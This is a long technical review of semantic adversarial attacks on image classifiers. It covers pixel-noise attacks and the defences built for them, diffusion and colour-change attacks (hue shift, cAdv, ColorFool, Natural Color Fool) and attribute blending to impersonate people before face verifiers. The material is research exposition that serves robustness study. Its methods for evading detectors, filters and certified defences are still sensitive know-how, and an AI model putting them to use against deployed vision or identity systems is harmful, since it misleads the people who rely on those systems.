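# Semantic adversarial attacks on image classifiers: changing colours, attributes and content instead of adding pixel noise

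## Pixel noise, the defences built for it, and what counts as a semantic change

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. An adversarial example is an input deliberately made or altered so that the classifier mislabels it while a person would still label it correctly. A semantic adversarial attack produces such inputs by changing something a person could name, such as the colour of a car, the expression on a face or the weather in a street scene. Since 2023, most attacks of this kind have used diffusion models, the type of image generator behind much text-to-image software.

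Semantic attacks grew out of research on a much narrower kind of change. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a small disturbance of the pixels, typically too faint for a person to see, could make a classifier mislabel an image it had classified correctly. A large literature on attacks and defences followed, most of which assumed that the attacker starts from a correctly classified image and may change its pixel values only slightly. This restriction made the problem measurable and shaped the defences, many of which work only if the attacker stays within the limit.

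### The pixel-bounded setting

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. Any change to the image can be written as a second list of the same length, usually called δ, that is added to the first. An Lp norm measures the size of δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

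The usual limit for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck", is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. An attack may change all 3,072 colour values in a picture, but none by more than 8 steps out of 255. For ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255. Repainting a red car blue changes many values by 100 or more, over twelve times the CIFAR-10 limit, so neither limit allows it.

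Inside the limit, the attacker looks for the most damaging change. Damage here means a high loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

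Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, L for the loss and ε for the limit. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside trains the classifier to withstand it.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. PGD begins at a random point within the limit, moves every value by a small fixed step α in that direction, pulls back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original, and repeats:

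xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇L(θ, xᵗ, y) )

The symbol Π stands for the pulling back. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took ten steps of 2/255 when attacking images during training and forty steps in many of their tests. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

The case for PGD as the standard test is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture applies only to attackers who keep to the same limit on pixel changes, so it doesn't cover one who changes the colour of a car.

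### What the attacker knows, and which error counts

PGD needs white-box access to the classifier, because it uses the model's weights to compute gradients. Attackers of deployed systems often have less access. With score-only access, they can submit images and see the probabilities, and with decision-only access they see only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, they prepare the image on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and rely on the target model misclassifying it in the same way.

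Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add a cap on the number of queries. A survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, likewise records the query budget separately from what the attacker knows about the model.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what score-only access allows. The study used an evolutionary search, without gradients, to find images on which two classifiers confidently disagreed. In each round, the search drew 22 candidate inputs for a fixed image generator, rendered them, read the probabilities that both classifiers assigned, and shifted the next round towards the better candidates. A run lasted at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 images. That number is trivial on one's own hardware but might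 not be against a paid service that monitors for unusual traffic.

Attacks also differ in the error they aim for. An untargeted attack on an image of a cat succeeds if the classifier gives it any label other than "cat", while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong label, such as "dog". Success rates for the two are not comparable, especially on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels. Many of these are similar to the correct label, so mistaking one breed of terrier for another counts as a success.

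### The defences and what they take for granted

The defences that need the least computation clean the image before the classifier receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail that the eye hardly registers, and adversarial noise tends to be in that detail. In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi similarly argued that the space of possible inputs is much larger than the task needs, which gives an attacker more ways to construct adversarial images. Their squeezers shrink this space, for example by reducing the number of shades per colour or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

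Squeezing can also be used to detect adversarial images. The predictions before and after squeezing should nearly agree on a normal image and differ sharply on an adversarial one. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that this test had a detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 87.50% on CIFAR-10, against the strongest attacks then known. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that such results hold only if the attacker does not know about the defence. More importantly for semantic attacks, the method depends on the harmful part of the image being fine-grained and fragile, whereas a car changed from red to blue is still blue after compression and smoothing.

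Other detectors look for statistical traces that distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. Gilmer and colleagues explain that these kept failing because attackers could adapt to the defender's model. An attack that ignores the model always produces the same distribution of inputs, which the defender can learn to recognise from samples. Once the attacker computes each image from the model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to learn. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many published detectors in this way. A detector that looks for noise can also miss semantic attacks, since a recoloured photograph need not contain any.

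Adversarial training, the outer half of Mądry and colleagues' formula, has held up better. At every training step, the defender attacks the current batch of images with PGD and trains the classifier on the results. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that an iteration with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. Adversarial training explicitly assumes that future attacks will belong to the same set as the attacks used in training. Even switching from one norm to another violates this assumption. *Auto-ART* (2026) also uses L2 and L1 attacks to test ten models from an L-infinity leaderboard, on the grounds that a score under one norm can hide failures under another.

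Randomised smoothing replaces the empirical test with a proof. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the winning label comes up with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, then no change with an L2 length below

(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can alter the outcome, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee covers every attack inside that radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The radius is small, however. Take σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and a very confident vote of 99% against 1%. The formula gives about 1.16. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, this allows each value to move by less than one step out of 255.

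Finally, purification passes the image through a generative model that is meant to redraw it without the adversarial change. This relies on the model separating adversarial changes from natural features, but a good semantic change is designed to look like a natural feature.

### The record on the standard benchmark

Most work on pixel-bounded robustness reports results to RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are variants of PGD that set their own step size, one untargeted and one targeted. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack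 became popular because its settings are fixed, it checks its own convergence and its attacks differ from one another.

Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017 against their own strongest attack. The current figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers that had no adversarial training.

| Test | Accuracy of the most robust model on clean images | Its robust accuracy | Best ordinary model on clean images |
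|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) holds all four records. It took the leading adversarially trained models, froze their weights and inserted a filter before each activation function. When the value of an internal feature is close to that feature's average over the training set, the filter replaces it with the average. It leaves values further from the average unchanged. Small deviations carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. The gain was modest, from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. When Bunzel compiled the data in July 2026, no model on the leaderboard was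 newer than 2024.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted curves to the results to estimate how much higher accuracy on attacked images can go. The curves flatten near 90% on CIFAR-10, and matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The researchers then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. In this small study, human accuracy on the attacked data was also about 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fitted its original label. Noise within a limit of 8/255 seems to be enough to change what some of these tiny pictures show. So even for pixel noise, the norm limit does not quite guarantee that the label stays true, which is largely its purpose.

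Robust accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a classifier draws its boundaries where people do. Reznik and colleagues showed 60 participants the 1,008 pictures from their evolutionary search, each built to make a pair of robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. The four classifiers correctly predicted 48.6% to 51.3% of the participants' choices, while the majority vote of other participants predicted 85.0% to 86.8%. The classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, because on every picture one of the pair matches the participant's choice and the other doesn't, so the result shows only that none of the four stood out. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement among participants.

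### Two definitions of an unrestricted example

Without a norm limit, there must be another way to ensure that the image still matches its label. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses human judgement. Let O be the set of all images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label people would give to image x, and f(x) the label the classifier gives. An unrestricted adversarial example is any x in O for which o(x) ≠ f(x). This definition requires no original image or distance measure. Pixel-bounded examples are the subset that also lie within ε of a correctly classified test image with the same human label.

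This definition is broad enough to include an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong, even if no attacker is involved. By that standard, the most robust ImageNet model in the table, which has 78.80% accuracy on clean images, already fails on unrestricted examples in about a fifth of the test set. Gilmer and colleagues, by contrast, reserve the term "adversarial example" for inputs that an attacker has deliberately designed.

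Song and colleagues used their definition to test certified defences, which come with a proof limiting how often small pixel changes can fool the classifier. They trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network, the generator, learns to draw images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Then they searched for generator inputs that produced images intended as one handwritten digit but classified as another. For the stronger of two certified classifiers, the proof showed that changing pixels by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could cause errors on at most 5.8% of images. Crowd workers confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of the synthetic images that fooled this classifier.

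The two percentages measure different things. Every synthetic image had fooled the classifier by construction, so 88.8% is the share that kept their intended label. For the digit 1, the share was only 57.3%. Song and colleagues point out that the experiment did not refute the proof, because the certificate covered only small changes to existing digits and the new digits were not small changes to old ones.

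A stricter definition comes from Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, who needed one they could check in a study with human raters. They begin with an original image x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. The attacker turns it into x′ by some transformation that no pixel norm defines. The result counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

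1. People give x′ the same label as x, going by the most frequent answer.
2. The classifier gives x′ a different label.
3. People do not notice the change: the average rating of how modified x′ looks differs from the average for original images by no more than a tolerance Δ, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2 in their own study.

The attack must start from a correctly classified image with one valid label, which rules out two easy ways to claim success. An attacker cannot submit a picture that the classifier already got wrong, or take a photograph of a cat on a sofa and change the answer from "cat" to "sofa". The third condition is fairly lenient because it compares the altered image with originals in general, so x′ can look different from x when the two are viewed side by side. ImageNet photographs are often old and badly lit, and an altered image may share those flaws without penalty.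 Pictures made from scratch, such as Song and colleagues' digits, would not qualify because the conditions refer to an original.

The term "semantic attack" conflates two requirements, that the image keeps its correct label and that people don't notice the change. A blue banana meets only the first, because it is still a banana but everyone will notice the colour. An attacked image of a horse that people no longer recognise as a horse fails the first, even though its pixels have barely changed.

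Whether an attack must preserve content or avoid suspicion depends on its audience. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border, so the pirate must preserve the content but doesn't need to hide the changes from them. In a contrasting example, a television advertisement secretly gives orders to a voice assistant. The sound must not arouse suspicion, but the attacker can choose what it contains. Evidence that people still give an image the same label is therefore not evidence that it looks unsuspicious, or vice versa.

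### How diffusion models make images

Training a diffusion model starts by ruining pictures. A fixed procedure mixes Gaussian noise into a real image x₀ over many small steps, until only noise remains. The state after t steps has a simple form:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the end. A neural network learns to estimate ε from the noisy image and the step number. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

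Because the formula links xₜ, x₀ and ε, a noise estimate at any step also implies a guess at the finished picture:

x̂₀ = ( xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂ ) / √aₜ

where ε̂ is the network's estimate. Early in the process this one-step estimate is vague, and it sharpens as the noise goes. It is useful to attackers because a classifier gives poor gradients on an image that is mostly noise, and much better ones on x̂₀. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemDiff*, rely on it for this reason. They also stress the order in which a picture takes shape: the early steps settle the content, and the late steps fill in detail. An attack that intervenes only late, when the gradients are clean, can change little except detail, and its output may end up resembling old-fashioned pixel noise.

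The original generation procedure adds a dash of fresh noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to many pictures. Denoising diffusion implicit models, or DDIM, allow that fresh noise to be zero:

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂

The same starting noise now always produces the same image, and generation needs far fewer steps. Because the process is deterministic, it can also run in reverse. DDIM inversion starts from a real photograph and computes a noisy latent code from which the model can regenerate it. An attacker can alter this code and then generate an image from it, a method that Alotaibi and Ahmed list among the established attacks on image classifiers. In practice the inversion is approximate, so the regenerated photograph may differ slightly from the original even if the code is not altered.

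Many current diffusion models save computation by working on a compressed version of the image, an approach called latent diffusion. The compression is done by an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the latent code for a 512×512 colour image has 48 times fewer values than the image itself. Each value affects a whole patch of the image, so a small change to the code can produce a coherent change in texture or shape. Some attacks put an Lp limit on the code, but Fazlija and colleagues still count them as unrestricted because the limit doesn't apply to the pixels.

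Left alone, a diffusion model produces a random plausible image. Guidance steers it. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier supplies a gradient at every step that pulls the picture towards a wanted class. With text guidance the model usually estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε̂(no text) + w · ( ε̂(text) − ε̂(no text) )

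A larger weight w makes the picture match the prompt more closely. An attacker can combine the two kinds of guidance. A prompt such as "a photo of a cat" can keep the content fixed, while the classifier under attack replaces the one normally used for guidance and its gradient moves the picture towards a wrong label.

### Automatic scores for realism

Papers on semantic attacks usually support their claims to realism with a computed score, most often FID or LPIPS. FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares two sets of images. A pretrained network turns every image into a list of features, and the score measures how far apart the two clouds of features lie in their means μ and covariances Σ:

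FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

A lower FID is better. Bartoldson and colleagues generated CIFAR-10 images with the same diffusion model and measured an FID of 35.54 with five steps per image and 1.82 with twenty. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares an altered image with its original. It passes both through a pretrained network and adds up the differences between their features at several layers, so identical images score 0.

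FID and LPIPS both have weaknesses that matter for semantic attacks. FID describes a whole set, so a few grotesque images among thousands of good ones barely change the score. LPIPS penalises any departure from the original, even a new paint colour that nobody would find odd. Neither measures whether the original label still applies. Fazlija and colleagues criticise attack papers that rely on automated metrics alone, since such metrics predict human perception poorly.

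## Changing only the colours of an image

Repainting a lorry doesn't change what it is, and people can recognise one even in a colour they have never seen on a lorry. Colour attacks exploit this by changing an image's colours while leaving every outline in place. They can move nearly every pixel value far beyond the limits that the usual defences assume.

### The hue-shift attack

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) published the first attack of this kind in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. They drew on shape bias, a finding from psychology that people name objects by shape more than by colour. To change colour without changing shape, the attack converts the image from red, green and blue into hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is a position on the colour wheel, running from 0 to 1 through red, yellow, green, blue and back to red. Saturation runs from 0, which is grey, to 1, which is the most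 vivid form of the colour. Value, a measure of brightness, is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue numbers.

Giving each pixel its own random hue would produce visible noise. The attack therefore shifts all pixels by the same two numbers:

H* = (H + δ_H) mod 1

S* = S + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1

V* = V

The search for those two numbers uses no gradients and needs only the predicted label, so decision-only access is enough. Each try draws δ_H at random from the whole colour wheel and δ_S at random from an interval around zero that widens as the tries go on. The first try changes only the hue, and large saturation changes, which make a picture nearly grey or garish, become possible only after many failures. The search stops when the predicted label changes or after 1,000 tries.

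On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard image network, from 93.6% to 5.7%, and that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 8.4%. An image counted as misclassified if any of up to 1,000 recoloured versions fooled the network. A single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of images. Hosseini and Poovendran also trained a VGG16 on randomly colour-shifted images. It kept 69.1% accuracy under the attack, but they expected other kinds of semantic change to fool it.

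The attacker can vary only two numbers and so has little control over which wrong label the classifier outputs. The targeted version of the attack succeeded in 35.4% of attempts on CIFAR-10. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) reports a success rate of only 1.2% on ImageNet. Later papers call the attack SemanticAdv, SemAdv or SAE, but SemanticAdv is also the name of a separate 2019 attack on face images.

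### Choosing colours that suit the object

A uniform shift recolours the whole image, so turning a red car blue also turns the driver's face blue. Later attacks tried to avoid such results, and most of them replaced HSV with colour spaces in which equal distances look roughly equal to the eye. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) compared RGB with CIELUV, a space modelled on human perception. Its attack, ReColorAdv, applies one smooth function to the whole image, so that all pixels of one colour change to the same new colour. In the paper's example, the RGB version had bright green blotches, while the CIELUV version looked more realistic. ReColorAdv also keeps each colour close to the original, which limits how much damage it can do.

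**cAdv**, an attack by Bhattad and colleagues, generates plausible colours with a colourisation network, a model trained to colour greyscale photographs. The network accepts hints, which are small samples of the right colour at chosen points, and a mask marking those points. cAdv discards the victim image's colours, keeps its lightness and uses the network to recolour it. An attacker with white-box access then adjusts the hints and the mask by gradient descent until the classifier gives the chosen wrong label.

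Bhattad and colleagues first tried adjusting the weights of the colourisation network. This fooled the classifier easily but gave unrealistic colours, often ones typical of the target class. Pictures altered to be classified as "golf cart" took on a green tint, like grass. In one picture of a car, the grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled the picture "tench", a freshwater fish, although the car was still plainly visible.

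Keeping the colourisation network's weights fixed avoids the worst of this, but some regions need further protection. For each pixel, the network estimates the probability of every colour. It gives grey most of the probability for a road, but spreads the probability across many colours for an umbrella. cAdv divides the image into eight clusters of similar colour, finds those where the network's estimates are most certain, and places 50 hints there to preserve the original colours. Drawing hints from more clusters makes the picture more realistic but the attack easier to undo. After JPEG compression, 52.3% of the attacked images still fooled the classifier with one protected cluster, compared with 38.2% with eight.

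**ColorFool** (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) uses fixed rules about which colours people find odd. A segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a type of object or surface, picks out people, vegetation, water and sky. The attack then changes colours in the CIELAB space, where L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b runs from blue to yellow. It never changes L or recolours people. It keeps vegetation on the green and yellow sides of the scales, and water and sky on the green and blue sides. Everything else, such as walls, curtains and cars, may take any colour. As in the hue-shift attack, the search is random and starts with small changes.

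These rules only slightly reduce the attack's success rate. On ImageNet, ColorFool fooled a ResNet-50 on 91.7% of images, compared with 94.8% for a version without protected regions. When the same images were given to a ResNet-18, the success rates were 34.8% and 36.2%. The hue-shift attack transferred better than either version, at 54.0%. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute its advantage to large changes across the whole image, including parts that are important for classification.

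**Natural Color Fool** was an attempt to get better transfer without unnatural colours. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, objected that ColorFool's four protected categories rested on its authors' intuition and that its other regions had no guide at all. They built a library from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, with 20 real colour schemes for each of 150 types of object or surface. The attack proceeds as follows:

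1. A segmentation network divides the image into regions.
2. The attack picks a random colour scheme from the library for each region and merges the schemes, weighted by area, into one target palette.
3. It recolours the image to match the palette. It does this for 50 random palettes and keeps the version that does most damage to a surrogate model.
4. It adjusts the recolouring slightly, in 15 gradient steps on the surrogate.
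5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 ten times and keeps the best result.

The recolouring in step 3 is a linear map. If x is the colour of a pixel, written as three CIELAB numbers, then

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H, where T Σ Tᵀ = Σ_H

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the image's colours, and μ_H and Σ_H are those of the target palette. The 3×3 matrix T stretches and rotates the distribution of the image's colours so that its covariance matches the palette's. Because the same matrix recolours the whole image, each region matches its own scheme from the library only approximately, and an object can still get an unrealistic colour when the palette is realistic for the scene.

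Natural Color Fool images transferred to another classifier better than those from three other colour attacks. Yuan and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to create the adversarial images and tested them on VGG-19, which misclassified 11.4% of the originals. VGG-19 misclassified 72.1% of the Natural Color Fool images, compared with 46.9% for the hue-shift attack, 40.8% for cAdv and 27.8% for ColorFool.

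### A worked example

A simple colour change shows why defences against pixel noise give so little protection against colour changes. If a 224×224 image has channel values from 0 to 1 and no red value above 0.9, 0.1 can be added to the red channel of every pixel without clipping any values. The image becomes slightly redder.

The largest change to any value is 0.1, or 25.5/255, more than six times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. The change affects 224² = 50,176 values, so its L2 length is

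√(50,176 × 0.1²) = 224 × 0.1 = 22.4

An attacker who changes all 150,528 values by the full 4/255 limit reaches an L2 length of only about 6.1. The smoothing certificate calculated earlier, with noise of 0.5 and a 99% vote, covers a radius of only about 1.16, roughly a nineteenth of the length of the red shift. A uniform change in red would fit inside that radius only if it were smaller than about 1.3 steps out of 255.

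Size is only part of the explanation. We can compare the red shift with noise of the same strength, which raises and lowers the red values by 0.1 in a chequerboard pattern. We then apply a simple filter that replaces each block of 2×2 pixels with its average.

| Change to the red channel | L-infinity size | L2 size | What remains after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 everywhere | 25.5/255 | 22.4 | +0.1 everywhere |
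| +0.1 and −0.1 alternating | 25.5/255 | 22.4 | 0 |

In each block, the noise adds 0.1 twice and subtracts it twice, so it cancels out. The red shift has the same norm but passes through intact. The two differ in spatial frequency, which is how quickly a change varies from one pixel to the next. Smoothing and compression mainly remove high frequencies, and recolouring a whole object is a low-frequency change.

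Filters remove only part of real adversarial noise, but in experiments, defences that use them have mostly worked better against noise than against low-frequency colour changes. Shamsabadi and colleagues ran a detector of the feature-squeezing type on photographs of scenes. It caught 95% of the images from the Basic Iterative Method, a close relative of PGD, but only 27% of hue-shifted images and 25% of ColorFool's. Bhattad and colleagues found that 42.6% of images from the standard version of cAdv, with four protected clusters, survived JPEG compression, compared with 12.7% for the Basic Iterative Method. The noise attacks did better when they reduced each colour channel to 32 shades, with 86.7% surviving compared with 69.7% of the cAdv images.

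Yuan and colleagues report that some filters even made Natural Color Fool more successful. The table shows their results for VGG-19, with images prepared on another surrogate, Inception-v3, and includes the errors on the original pictures for comparison. ComDefend and NRP are neural networks trained to clean images.

| Treatment before classification | Errors on originals | Errors on recoloured images | Difference in percentage points |
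|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 57.7% | 46.3 |
| JPEG compression | 17.4% | 62.6% | 45.2 |
| ComDefend | 28.2% | 73.5% | 45.3 |
| NRP | 16.8% | 66.2% | 49.4 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 26.7% | 37.9% | 11.2 |

For JPEG and ComDefend, the apparent boost to the attack is about as large as the damage the filter does to ordinary pictures, so the filtering itself had little effect on the attack. Converting the image to greyscale removed most of the attack's effect because it discards the colours that the attack changed. It also more than doubled the errors on ordinary pictures, which is a serious drawback, at least for a network trained on colour images.

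### Outside the guarantee is not the same as wrong

The worked example shows that the red shift lies outside the set of changes that the defences cover, but not that a defended classifier would get the redder picture wrong. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that their radius is the best possible, but only in the sense that for any change longer than the radius, some classifier with the same vote probabilities would fail. The classifier in use may not be that one. For instance, a network that began by subtracting the average of each colour channel would give the same answer before and after the red shift, however large the shift and however small the certified radius.

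Whether a model fails on recoloured images therefore has to be tested, and the result depends heavily on how hard the attacker searches. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) optimised a single hue shift per image with ten gradient steps and left saturation unchanged. They attacked two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially against pixel noise.

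| Dataset and training | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after the hue shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.0% | 70.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 62.4% | 38.1% |

Training against pixel noise gave no protection. On both datasets, the adversarially trained network lost a larger share of the images it had originally classified correctly. Still, the 70.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far above the 8.4% that Hosseini and Poovendran measured on a comparable model. Their search had up to 1,000 tries and could also push saturation to extremes. This suggests that most CIFAR-10 pictures stay correctly classified under a moderate search over hue, while nearly all have some combination of hue and saturation that fools the network.

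Natural Color Fool gives similar evidence, for realistic colours, that recolouring by itself does modest harm and that most of the damage comes from selecting the colours. Inception-v3 misclassified 19.2% of the original test images and 27.3% of those recoloured with schemes drawn at random from the library. Choosing the most damaging of 50 palettes raised the error rate to 51.6%, and the full search raised it to 83.8%.

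### When recolouring changes the label or looks wrong

Shape bias is a tendency, and how far an attacker can rely on it depends on the labels. CIFAR-10 is a favourable case because none of its ten classes depends on colour, so a purple frog is still a frog. ImageNet is less favourable. Fazlija and colleagues illustrate colour attacks with a photograph labelled "green lizard", and they describe the colouring of the Natural Color Fool version as prominent, unrealistic and red. A biologist might still recognise the species, but someone choosing between ImageNet's lizards could reasonably pick another, and then the classifier's changed answer would not clearly be a mistake.

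None of the four papers that introduced the hue-shift attack, cAdv, ColorFool and Natural Color Fool included a test in which people named the objects in the altered images. They all assume that the correct label stays the same, which is probably true for a repainted car but doubtful for fruit, birds and other things that people tell apart partly by colour.

The evidence that the pictures look natural is also uneven. Bhattad and colleagues showed crowd workers an attacked image beside its original for three seconds and asked which was real. Workers picked the cAdv version 47.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although its largest pixel change averaged 114 out of 255. They picked images with ordinary adversarial noise, enlarged to a maximum of about 88 out of 255, only 33.2% of the time. People evidently tolerate a smooth change of colour much better than noise of similar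 size.

ColorFool and Natural Color Fool test whether their images look natural with a weaker measure, an automatic score called NIMA that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph. ColorFool's ImageNet images scored 5.24, against 5.23 for the originals. But the version without protected regions, which Shamsabadi and colleagues themselves call unrealistic, also scored 5.24. On CIFAR-10, even hue-shifted images scored higher than the originals. NIMA therefore cannot support a claim that the colours are natural, because it does not separate green skin from normal skin.

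Yuan and colleagues observed that the hue-shift attack tends to distort the whole picture, that cAdv leaves local patches of odd colour, and that ColorFool produces garish colours in the regions it doesn't protect. They judged their own images to be very natural. Fazlija and colleagues later tested three of the attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The hue shift fooled the model on 14.2% of images, cAdv on 30.8% and Natural Color Fool on 92.2%. On average, human raters judged all three sets of pictures to be modified.

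## Changing one attribute of a face

Colour attacks leave every outline in place, but an attacker with an image generator can redraw part of a picture to change one nameable property, such as a person's expression or glasses. Faces became the usual test case because of CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as hair colour and smiling. In *SemanticAdv* (2019), Qiu, Xiao and colleagues used StarGAN to build an attack. StarGAN is a GAN that takes a photograph and a list of wanted attributes and redraws the face to match.

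SemanticAdv mainly targets face verifiers, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. A verifier turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts the pair if the distance between the two embeddings is below a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the verifier wrongly accepts fewer pairs that show different people. SemanticAdv attempts impersonation, a demanding type of targeted attack in which the altered photograph of one person has to match a photograph of a specific other person.

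### Two ways to blend two faces

The attack describes the attributes of a photograph x by a vector c of zeros and ones. Flipping one entry, for example from "not blond" to "blond", gives c_new, and the generator G draws the edited face G(x, c_new). The attacker then searches for a harmful mixture of the two versions. The simpler method blends the attribute vectors, using a single number α between 0 and 1:

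c* = α · c + (1 − α) · c_new

x* = G(x, c*)

With α at 0.5, the generator draws hair that is halfway to blond.

The other method works inside the generator, which has two halves. The encoder turns the photograph and its attributes into a feature map, a grid of numbers with many channels, and the decoder turns the feature map into a picture. The attack computes one feature map for each version of the face and blends them:

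f* = β ⊙ G_enc(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ G_enc(x, c_new)

x* = G_dec(f*)

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. β is a tensor, here an array of the same shape as the feature map, so every entry of the map has its own mixing proportion between 0 and 1. The attacker adjusts β by gradient descent to minimise

max{ κ, d(x*, x_tgt) } + λ · L_smooth(β)

The first term is the adversarial one. It measures the distance d between the embeddings of the altered face and of the target person's photograph, and it stops rewarding progress once the distance falls to the threshold κ. The second term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring positions of β:

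L_smooth(β) = Σ ‖β(h+1, w) − β(h, w)‖² + Σ ‖β(h, w+1) − β(h, w)‖²

This favours patches of constant value over speckle, and λ sets how much smoothness counts.

### The attribute or a hidden pattern?

Qiu and colleagues took 112×112-pixel images of 1,280 people from CelebA and gave each person a target. They chose 17 attributes, mostly of expression and hair colour, that should not change a person's identity, and made one adversarial image per attribute. They attacked a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101, each in two versions trained with different loss functions. The table gives the results for one ResNet-101, at thresholds at which it wrongly matches one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

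| Method | Success at 1 in 1,000 | Success at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the attribute only, best of 17 | 0.08% | 0% |
| Blending the attribute vectors (α) | 0.08% | 0% |
| Blending the feature maps (β) | 100% | 99.45% |

At the looser threshold, tuning α had the same success rate as editing the attribute alone on all four verifiers, between 0.08% and 0.31%, or one to four of the 1,280 faces. Nearly all of the attack's success therefore comes from β. Qiu and colleagues agree in their appendix, where they attribute the success to the adversarial perturbation that the blending adds.

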